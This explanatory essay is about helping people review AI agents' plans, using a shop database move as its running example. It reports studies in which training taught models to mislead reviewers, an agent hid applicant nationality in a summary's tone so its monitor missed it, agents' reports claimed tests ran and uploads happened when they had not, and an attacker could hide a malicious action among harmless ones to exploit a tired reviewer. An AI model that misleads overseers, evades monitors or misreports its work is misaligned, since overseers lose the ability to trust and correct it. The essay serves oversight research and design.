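Training can raise the approval rate to 70% by increasing the share of sound plans from 50% to 60%. It can also reach 70% by making faulty plans more convincing, so that reviewers approve 50% of them instead of 40%. If approval is the only reward, both changes earn the same reward.

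Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training had unintentionally taught models to mislead people. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within three to ten minutes. After training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

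In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on this result. They examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories, so it could only score whether an argument sounded right. The model in training received extracts that were too short to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

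They re-ran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. The problem also disappeared when they used the newer model but cut the stories short again, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation, although the model learned little in that test. They still accept the general risk, and point out that training on users' feedback has already caused it in real products.

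The correction isn't very reassuring for plan review. A person who approves a five-line plan without opening any files is much like a reward model that never saw the story. If developers train agents on such approvals, as Mitchell and colleagues feared, they may recreate the conditions that made the original experiment go wrong.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study of 76,977 people in which prompting and the later stages of training raised persuasiveness far more than a model's size did. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do, and that users prefer and trust the models that do this.

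True claims still have an advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for true or false answers in conversation with people who never learned the results. The assistants persuaded people 81% of the time when the answer was true and 48% when it was false. Feedback on results, which plan reviewers seldom get, helped people protect themselves, at least against short written hints. People who got it relied on unhelpful hints 29% of the time at first and 4% by the end.

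### Rewarding each step for its expected value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for agents whose plans people can't fully check. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything that follows:

credit for a step = reward now + expected later rewards

An agent can therefore learn to do something early on that makes its later work look better than it is. The new method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

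credit for a step = reward now + the overseer's estimate of its future value

After the agent takes a step, an overseer (a person or another AI model) judges how useful the step will be without seeing how it turns out. Training uses only this score and any immediate reward. The next step gets its own score, and its success or failure never changes the credit for the earlier step. The optimization is called "myopic" because it covers only the current step, even though the overseer's approval is "non-myopic" and takes later consequences into account.

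In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness, and the program's score depended on passing those tests. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With the new method, the agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

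For example, suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program then scores 0.5, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program then scores 1.0. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.4 and 1.8, so it favours trivial tests. The new method compares only 0.9 and 0.8 when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours thorough tests.

A second experiment is closer to plan review because a monitor read what the agent wrote. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that using nationality would improve the agent's score. With ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor did not detect it. The agent described the loan as small compared with a Welsh teacher's income, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical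 English applicant had left after expenses. An agent trained with the new method did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

Both safety and performance depend on the overseer's foresight. In a simple grid game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's estimates. With larger errors, the agent had to learn from more steps of real reward to do well, but learning from more steps also made cheating more likely. An overseer who doesn't think of the shop's mailing program would still reward the five-line plan. The method stops training from rewarding strategies that succeed because of what the overseer has missed, but it doesn't help the overseer foresee more.

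The method also leaves the agent a reason to win over the overseer within a single step. If a whole plan counts as one step, the agent still gains by making the plan sound better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough to judge accurately. They also accept some loss of performance, because an agent trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In January 2025, they advised against using the method on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm was limited. Agents have since become far more capable, so that advice may need reconsidering.

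*RLHS* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. People, or models standing in for them, give feedback only after seeing a simulation of what happened next, so an agent gains less from persuading them to expect a good outcome. In the shop's case, a simulation that included the mailing program would expose the fault, which an overseer relying on foresight might miss. But Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating returned in the loan task when approval depended on simulated outcomes. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether it is more dangerous for overseers to lack foresight or for agents to learn to exploit how people measure outcomes.

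### Reports that claim too much

An agent's report on finished work matters for plan review because the next plan often relies on it. If the shop's agent says that the copy passed all its tests, the owner has less reason to question a plan to switch the databases over.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with their logs. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so the reports naturally left out most of the work. More worryingly, some claims had no support in the logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the text of the test files but never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

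The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found support in the log for 36. Because of that selection, the result isn't an estimate for all claims. An AI model that checked the same 99 claims accepted 66, including 37 that the human check had rejected. Having a second model read the report may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

Reports also resembled the plan more, and the work less, when the agent had departed from its plan. The measure behind this finding is

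share of the report's steps found in the plan − share found in the log

counting only steps that appear in the same order. If an agent plans to read, edit and test, but reads and edits twice, a report of "read, edit, test" scores 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. Part of the pattern is built into this measure. When the log contains the whole plan in order, anything that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be above zero. The finding fits the idea that agents report what they meant to do, but is weaker evidence for it than the strong correlation suggests.

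A report could also mislead even if the agent did everything it describes. Suppose an agent runs experiments to improve a method, achieves a small part of the gain it was asked for, and reports the result as a success. Someone using that report to decide whether to fund the next round of experiments would have a false impression of the results.

### What should a model disclose when a person must judge its plan?

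AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is, and should volunteer information the user would probably want. Under the constitution, a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile right before a potentially destructive action. But because waiting can waste a lot of time, Claude should also look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse.

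The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on agreeing limits in advance. The user and the model should settle which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to check back. The model should also state its assumptions when a request is unclear, express uncertainty that matters to the user's decision, and warn about side effects, particularly those that are hard to undo. Agreed limits give a reviewer something definite to hold the agent to, while Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement in unforeseen situations.

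Under either document, an agent that knew about the shop's nightly mailing should mention it. An agent that has overlooked the mailing can't disclose it, but it can still say what it has and hasn't checked. Writing "I have not looked at which programs read this table" is useful even if the agent has never heard of the mailing program, because the owner may know which programs do. Readers rarely notice by themselves that a check is missing.

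One objection is that fuller disclosure makes plans too long to read. If the agent listed every file it opened and every assumption it made, the one line that mattered would be hard to find among forty others. The user might then approve the plan without reading it, and the agent could still claim to have disclosed everything.

The objection is right about indiscriminate disclosure, but agents' plans already contain text that could be cut. In the web tasks studied by Aghzal and colleagues, plans based on human annotations averaged 3.0 steps, while plans by OpenAI's GPT-5 nano averaged 5.5. About 29% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan. When the model wrote in a formal planning language, the average fell to 4.4 steps and the unmatched share to 15%. Cutting unnecessary steps would make room for a few lines about what the agent assumed and what it didn't check.

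Choosing those lines is harder. The agent has to judge what could change the reader's decision, and it may get this wrong for the same reason the plan is wrong. A fixed rule can help with some kinds of work. For a database move, the agent could always list the fields it will drop and say whether it has checked which programs use them. In the shop's plan, that would add two lines: "Not copied: unsubscribed" and "Not checked: which programs read this table".

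If users send back plans with open questions more often than plans without them, an agent trained on their approvals will learn to leave the questions out.

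## Which ways of presenting a plan help people review it?

An agent that lists what it hasn't checked shows the reviewer where to start. Designers can also change what appears next to the plan, what the reviewer does before deciding, and who else examines it. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on AI agents' plans, so much of the evidence comes from other tasks in which people accept or reject a computer's advice.

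### Showing predicted outcomes and uncertainty

Predicting a plan's consequences in your head is hard, so one remedy is for the agent to do some of the prediction and show the result. A US Army Research Laboratory model of agent transparency distinguishes three levels of information that an agent can give: what it proposes, why, and what it expects to happen, including how sure it is.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested it on people who directed unmanned vehicles in simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered another as its second choice. In three of every eight missions the recommended plan was wrong, because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Each participant used three displays. The first showed only the basic plan, the second added the agent's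 reasons, and the third also added what the agent was unsure of. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports the results, from which d′ can be worked out:

| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

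Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not find the work harder. Short notes on uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", showed people where to look.

These participants had some advantages over most reviewers. More than a third of the recommendations were wrong, which gave them a reason to stay alert, and they always had a second plan to choose. The study is also weak evidence about the effect of showing predicted outcomes, because the third display added information about uncertainty, not a forecast.

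When researchers added forecasts, the results were mixed. In one of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, people who saw how each route would affect their total resources used more fuel than people who saw only the reasons. In another, predicted outcomes helped people understand what a robot was doing and would do next, but the benefit was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. In a third, giving reasons reduced wrong acceptances, but adding the age of each report cancelled that improvement. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe's thesis on ships that avoid collisions automatically, found that transparency affected people's situational awareness and performance, but not their mental workload.

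*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments by the same research team, in which people chose between two vehicles with the help of an automated recommendation. A detailed display of how the system had scored each vehicle made people faster and more likely to accept good advice, but no more likely to reject bad advice. It also increased their general tendency to agree. In the two newest experiments, participants could choose when to see the details. They did so on only 41% of missions, and no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

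How the two displays showed a plan's weak points may explain part of this. When Tatasciore and colleagues' system overlooked something relevant, such as rain, the sign was a symbol missing from a graph, and people are poor at noticing what is missing. The notes in the study by Mercado and colleagues stated the weak point directly. If this explanation is right, a plan should give less space to its justification and more to what could make it wrong.

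An agent that has overlooked the nightly mailing, however, will probably forecast that customers notice nothing.

### Previews computed from the real system

A preview shows what a plan would do, based on output from the system it would affect rather than the agent's description. In a dry run, a program works out its changes without making them. For example, Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, lists what it would add, change and destroy before making any changes. A plan can also be previewed by carrying it out on a copy of the system and comparing the copy with the original.

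Previews supply details that the description leaves out and calculate some of the plan's consequences for the reviewer. For the shop, comparing the two tables would show that only the old one has an "unsubscribed" field, but the owner would still have to know why that matters. A test run of the mailing program on the copied data would also show that the number of recipients had risen from 11,500 to 12,400.

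The same count would reveal marks that the agent had copied in a form the mailing program doesn't recognise, which comparing field names would miss.

Previews have blind spots of their own:

- They cover only the programs that someone included. A dry run of the copying would finish without a hint of the mailing.
- They can go out of date. If customers unsubscribe between the preview in the afternoon and the switch at night, the numbers change. Terraform can save a previewed plan and refuse to carry it out if its record of the system has changed since.
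- Some values don't exist yet, such as an address that a cloud provider will assign during the work.
- They can't show how people outside the system will react.

A preview can also be dangerous if it isn't isolated. Running the mailing program "as a test" on a copy of the data would send real emails if the program has no test mode. If the agent summarises the preview instead of passing on the output, the reviewer again has to rely on the agent's account.

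The case for previews rests more on logic than on experiments. The analysis of 290 file-handling accidents found 31 in which the user saw a command but not its effect on the files. A preview would have shown the effect, but those users might not have read it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* recommends a related aid, an automatic warning when a step receives the wrong kind of input, but did not test it. The main drawbacks of previews are the work of building a safe copy and the length of the output. One line with the two totals is more useful than a list of 12,400 changed records.

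### Thinking before seeing the suggestion

The pilots who started with a computer's route on the screen judged the alternatives differently from those who didn't. A cognitive forcing function is meant to prevent such influence by making people think before they can accept a suggestion.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The analysis covered 199 people.

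| Help | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed the AI, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to succeed when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. It made no difference to overall success. Since three quarters of the AI's suggestions were right, the figures imply that success fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the shop's case, avoiding one bad plan would be worth losing a few good suggestions.

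Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and this group did like them less. A company that chooses a design by user ratings could therefore choose the one with which people miss the most faults.

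The AI can also avoid an early suggestion by presenting evidence on several possibilities without recommending one. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this kind of design with recommendations in an experiment with 290 people. Both groups performed equally well, but recommendations led people to require less evidence and so changed which mistakes they made. Experts were just as susceptible as novices.

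Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions about AI-made plans, although participants had already seen the plan and a draft. One question asked them to choose a step and say what the AI had assumed, and another asked them to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. The assumptions question reduced overreliance most without adding to mental load, and asking both was no better. But users rated the what-if question as more helpful. As noted earlier, the ranking depends on the statistical model, so it is more a hypothesis to test than an established finding.

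The shop's plan suggests why it might be better to ask about assumptions than about failures. An owner who asks what happens if line 2 fails will think of lost records and be reassured by the backup. If the owner instead asks what line 1 assumes, they may answer that customers need only four fields, and then wonder whether that is true.

For plan review, the simplest version is for the agent to ask a question before it shows the plan, such as "What must stay the same for your customers?" This helps with the comparison step, because the owner writes down requirements before the plan's wording can make them forget any. Answering takes about a minute per plan, and people who approve plans all day would probably start typing anything that lets them continue.

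### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the project has been a disaster. Everyone writes down reasons on their own, the team shares them in turn, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The method is meant to help people think of the right failure, and it also lets them criticise a plan without seeming disloyal.

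In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself. Klein cited this study when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The study does not show this, since the researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not check whether they were correct.

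In a later experiment that came closer to plan review, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing pros and cons. A drop in confidence is useful only if it is larger for faulty plans than for sound ones. As with unpacking, a list of vivid failures could make people stop more plans of both kinds. A test using plans with and without planted faults could show whether this happens.

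The wording of the premortem probably matters too. If the shop owner imagines that "the move failed", they will think of lost records and broken programs, but in the harmful case every step of the move succeeds. A better prompt would be "Every step worked, and tomorrow morning your customers are angry. Why?" That would get the owner thinking about messages, orders and prices, and from there they could easily think of the nightly offers. A premortem takes one person a few minutes and a team longer, so it suits a database move better than a routine change.

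### Plans that people can edit and question

An editable plan lets a reviewer supply a fact that the agent lacks, such as where to buy a laptop charger. Microsoft's Magentic-UI shows the plan as a list of steps that people can add to, change or delete. Mozannar and colleagues tested this kind of help using an AI model that simulated a user and had extra information about each task. The agent completed about 52% of the tasks with this help and 30% without it. The test shows that the right information helps, but it didn't measure whether real people would know which information to offer.

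Even with editing tools, reviewers have to find a plan's faults themselves. In the user study in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, 13 people from an industrial research lab repaired AI-made plans, shown as diagrams of connected steps, for answering questions such as how many chapters a Harry Potter book has on average. With basic tools, participants could edit single steps or ask for a new version of the whole plan. Richer tools also let them revise a selected part, or merge and split steps automatically.

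The richer tools made structural editing feel less demanding (3.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but participants using them got the right final answer in 64% of tasks, compared with 71% with the basic tools. The sample was too small to show that the richer tools reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that they improved it. Participants looked at intermediate results early in a session, but as they got tired they checked less and accepted whatever seemed plausible.

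When reviewers ask for a change, they then have to review the revised plan. In a separate test without users, the researchers gave AI models faulty plans and a correct instruction for repairing each one. On a set of maths problems, models reached the right answer 84% of the time when they rewrote the whole plan, compared with 55% when they rewrote only the selected part without seeing the rest. But models rewriting the whole plan sometimes changed steps they hadn't been asked to change. A tool that marks every difference from the previous version would save the reviewer from rereading everything.

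The effort of objecting also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. In plan mode, approval usually takes one click, while an objection takes a typed explanation. Buttons for common questions, such as "What will this remove?" or "Which programs use this?", would reduce that difference in effort. The answers are most useful when the agent rereads the files before responding, since otherwise it will only rephrase the plan.

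### A second model as critic

A second AI model can read the plan and list possible faults. It doesn't get tired, and it may draw on more knowledge of databases than the owner has. Its usefulness depends on whether people make better decisions with its help.

Research on finished code is somewhat encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

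Later results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Simple forms of help gave them no overall advantage, although in one of the paper's two studies, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong. In the other study, participants recorded a first impression, saw the AI's answer and then researched the question online, some of them with a list of suggestions for checking it. Despite having stated a view first, both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong.

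Most of the 2026 evidence concerns AI reviewers working alone. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, but it replaces the person's judgement, so this result doesn't show that people would judge better with AI advice. AI reviewers can also object far too often. One in the study by Chen and colleagues rejected 58% of correct answers.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and a critic flags 90% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about one warning in six is correct. A reviewer who checks a dozen warnings and finds ten groundless may stop reading them.

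Silence from the critic can mislead too. Suppose the critic finds 70% of faults and the owner alone would find 40%. If they miss different faults independently and the owner acts on every correct warning, together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 82%

If the owner stops looking whenever the critic raises no objection, the figure goes back to 70%.

A critic that sees only the five lines can't tell a harmful plan from a safe one with the same wording, and neither can a person. Designers should therefore give the critic access to the files and require evidence for each warning. A warning such as "This plan may affect other programs" doesn't help the owner, because it is true of almost any plan. The owner can check a specific warning, such as "The mailing program reads the unsubscribed field, which the new table lacks," and this limits the harm if the warning is false.

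### The five-line plan, rewritten

The best-supported changes are to state what is uncertain and to ask for the reviewer's requirements first. Previews have less experimental support, but they alone supply facts that neither the agent nor the owner has thought of. A version of the shop's plan that uses all of these could begin with the question "What must stay the same for your customers?" and then show:

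1. Create a customers table in the new database with fields for name, email, postal address and order history. Not copied: "unsubscribed", which has a mark in 900 records.
2. Copy all 12,400 customer records from the old database into the new table.
3. Check that both databases hold the same number of records. This does not check what the records contain.
4. After closing time, switch over the six programs that have read the old table in the past 30 days. In a test on a copy, five gave the same results as before. The nightly mailing would go to 12,400 customers instead of 11,500.
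5. Keep the old database as a backup for 30 days. It can restore records but cannot recall emails.

Not checked: programs that run less than once a month.

The recipient count in line 4 exposes the problem. An owner who reads it only has to realize that a database move shouldn't add 900 people to a mailing list, which takes no foresight or knowledge of databases. The note in line 1 also helps, but only if the owner knows or asks what the field does. The opening question may or may not remind the owner of the opt-outs.

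The count appears only because the agent followed a fixed rule to test every program that had recently read the table. An agent that chose the programs by its own judgement could leave out the mailing for the same reason it left out the field. The rule also has a gap, disclosed in the last line, because the six programs would not include one that sends a Christmas offer once a year.

This version is more than twice as long as the original, and nobody has tested whether shop owners would read it to the end. If they wouldn't, the agent should put the changed recipient count at the top.

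### How to test a design

Product teams often judge an approval screen by how smoothly people get through it. *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco's guide for designers, recommends showing users a plan before any significant action, with buttons to proceed, edit the plan or take over. One of its measures of success is that users accept more than 85% of plans without editing them.

That can be a reasonable target for the agent, since good plans need few edits, and Yocco tells readers to adjust it to the risk. As a target for the review screen, it rewards approval even when a plan is faulty. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are faulty. A perfect reviewer accepts only the 80 sound plans unedited and misses the target. To exceed 85%, reviewers must let at least six faulty plans through unedited, and someone who approves everything scores 100%. Yocco also suggests testing whether people can list the steps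 ten seconds after the plan disappears, but this tests memory rather than judgement. A more useful measure in the same guide is whether people spend longer on plans that the agent is less sure about.

Satisfaction ratings are also an unreliable guide to which designs help people review plans. Buçinca and colleagues' participants handled the AI's mistakes best when using the designs they liked least. Ghosh and colleagues' participants preferred the less effective question. People found the richer editing tools easier to use, but the tools didn't lead to better plans.

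A better test uses planted faults. The researcher collects real plans, has specialists confirm that they are sound, and alters some of them. The faults should vary, because a display may help reviewers catch one kind and not another. For the shop, one altered plan could contain a visible mistake such as the wrong switch-over time, another could drop a field, and a third could store the marks in the wrong form. Reviewers then see the plans in the old or the new display, chosen at random, and say what is wrong with any plan they stop. The researcher counts a catch only if the reviewer's reason matches the planted fault. The researcher also keeps the agent from carrying out the altered plans.

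The test also needs to include sound plans, to measure false alarms. Suppose a new display raises the catch rate from 50% to 70% but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. Sensitivity, d′, falls from about 1.3 to 1.0. The display has made people more suspicious and slightly worse at telling good plans from bad. A team that already lets too many faulty plans through might still want it, but should know that reviewers will also flag more sound plans. A single accuracy score can also hide a difference between designs, as it would have for the two that Benk and Miller compared.

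Such a test is hard to make realistic without thousands of reviews. A researcher needs about 95 reviews of faulty plans for each display to have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%. If half of the plans are faulty, that means 190 reviews per display, but reviewers will soon expect faults. If one plan in 50 is faulty, which is closer to ordinary work, it means about 4,750. A large company could reach that number by occasionally planting faults in the plans its employees normally review, with their knowledge.

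## Which decisions should reach a human reviewer, and when?

A clearer display helps only if someone reads it, and nobody supervising a busy agent can read everything carefully. An organisation has to choose which requests a person reviews. It also has to choose when, because a question that is hard to answer before the work starts may be easy an hour later.

### Reviewing 50 requests instead of 1,000

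Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. A reviewer who looks at all of them catches 14% of the harmful ones, about the same share as in Anthropic's test of permission prompts:

10 × 0.14 = 1.4

Now suppose that 50 of the requests are for irreversible actions, and that 8 of the 10 harmful requests are among them. The reviewer looks only at these 50 and catches 60% of the harmful ones:

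8 × 0.60 = 4.8

The reviewer stops more than three times as many harmful requests when reading 50 requests instead of 1,000. Reading all 1,000 at 15 seconds each takes just over four hours, enough time to spend five minutes on each of the 50. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that, when human capacity is fixed, reviewing everything leaves less scrutiny for each case.

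The example assumes that the sorting sends most of the harmful requests to the reviewer and that nobody looks at the other 950, so two harmful requests go through. It also treats all harms as equally bad. If irreversible harm is worse, the case for reviewing the 50 is stronger.

The jump from 14% to 60% is the most doubtful assumption. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, a reviewer who saw only the 50 requests would stop 1.4 harmful ones, no more than a reviewer who saw all 1,000. The participants in Yan's study caught about 60%, but they read plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Sending people fewer requests may therefore save a lot of work without stopping more harm, unless the requests also become easier to judge.

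The result also depends on the sorting:

| Harmful requests among the 50 | Stopped at a 60% catch rate | Stopped at a 17% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With a 60% catch rate, reviewing only the 50 beats reviewing everything if they include at least three of the ten harmful requests.

The shop's plan shows how sorting actions by reversibility can fail. The owner can delete the new table, copy the records again and switch the programs back, so every step looks reversible. The emails can't be unsent, but the mailing program sends them, not the agent. A rule that covers only the agent's own actions would let the plan through without review. A better rule would also cover what other programs do with the data the agent changes.

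Random checks of the unreviewed requests would reveal such failures only slowly. If two of the 950 are harmful, a random sample of 50 has about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them. An organisation could learn faster by planting requests it knows are harmful and counting how many reach a human reviewer.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum reliability of 20%. When an automated check sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Real reviewers also make many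 mistakes when fresh.

The same simulation suggests that an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the check sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after only 50 harmless ones. When it sent 26%, the reviewer still caught the malicious action after almost 100 harmless ones.

### Reviewing in stages, when more is visible

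The shop owner can review the move in stages instead of judging all of it in advance. The agent could first create and fill the new table while every program still uses the old one. The owner or a program could then compare the two real tables, so the owner wouldn't have to imagine the new one. Next, the agent could switch the programs that only display records to the new table. It would switch the mailing program last, after the owner had seen how many people were on that night's list.

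At each stage, the owner can inspect more and has to predict less, but the review still has to come before the harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". In the shop, the owner's last chance to prevent the harm is just before two in the morning, long after the agent has finished.

Reviewing in stages takes longer because the agent has to wait for answers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends pausing only the work that depends on the held action. While the owner considers the mailing list, the agent could keep testing the backup.

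A small trial limits the harm from whatever the reviewer fails to foresee. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that a random trial of n cases includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the shop, 900 of 12,400 customers had opted out, or about 7.3%. A trial mailing to 100 randomly chosen customers would almost certainly include some of them, and would send an unwanted email to about seven people on average, instead of 900. But a fault that affects one customer in 1,000 would appear in such a trial only about 10% of the time. A trial on the 100 newest customers could also miss the opt-out problem, because they may not have had time to unsubscribe. Someone also has to check who received the trial emails, because the mailing program won't report an error.

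### Undo and limits set in advance

If a person can easily undo a change, they can wait to see its effects before deciding whether to keep it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system built for this purpose. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept its own changes. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and go back to an earlier state.

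The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent judged the changes consistent with the goal, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less.

Undo can't reverse everything, such as a sent email. In the accident reports the researchers studied, 40% of the harm with a known outcome was unrecoverable, in some cases because an agent had leaked a secret. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. People can also undo only what they notice. In about one in six of the cases where the researchers could tell, the person affected noticed the harm late or not at all.

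A limit set in advance can stop an action that would cause irreversible harm, even if nobody foresaw the harm. Suppose the owner requires the nightly mailing to stop and ask if the number of recipients rises by more than 5% from one night to the next. The usual number is 11,500, so the limit is 12,075. After the switch, the program tries to email 12,400 people and stops. The owner doesn't need to know about the missing field. But the rule works only because somebody thought to limit recipients, and it would miss a fault that replaced 900 recipients with 900 people who had opted out.

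Limits can also loosen as an agent proves reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements only when performance data justify it. When harm is rare, this requires a long record, because an agent that does serious harm in 3% of its tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 tasks without causing any (0.97¹⁰⁰). A good record on small code changes is also weak evidence that an agent can move a database safely.

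### Can an AI supervisor decide what may proceed?

An automated check can screen every action and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI models supervise another model's irreversible actions in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one type of task, the supervised agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, which meant finding the current policy, deducting earlier refunds and ignoring a false claim in the customer's message.

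The supervisor reviewed a recording of the agent's work. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or final sign-off, it was shown the run so far and the next action. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but could replace only one action per run. It was not told whether the run would fail.

When a supervisor stepped in, the researchers restored the simulation to that exact point, carried out the replacement action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, and another five times with the agent's own action:

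effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the agent's own action

The comparison matters because an agent sometimes recovers from a mistake when it gets a second try. The researchers subtracted 5 points for each intervention, then averaged the scores over 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Gain in success on failing runs | Succeeding runs in which it stepped in | Net score |
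|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

Supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but not always at the right point or with the right action, so many still failed. The difference between the top two supervisors is too small to be meaningful. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, which suggests that constant supervision need not be expensive.

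The researchers also gave four of these models the full record of each failed run, told them it had failed and asked for the one action that would have saved it. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points with this hindsight, but only 30.6 as a live supervisor. Its live interventions often came early and told the agent to read a document or an order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake afterward. The other three models showed no clear difference between hindsight and live supervision. A model that explains failures well may therefore not be good at preventing them.

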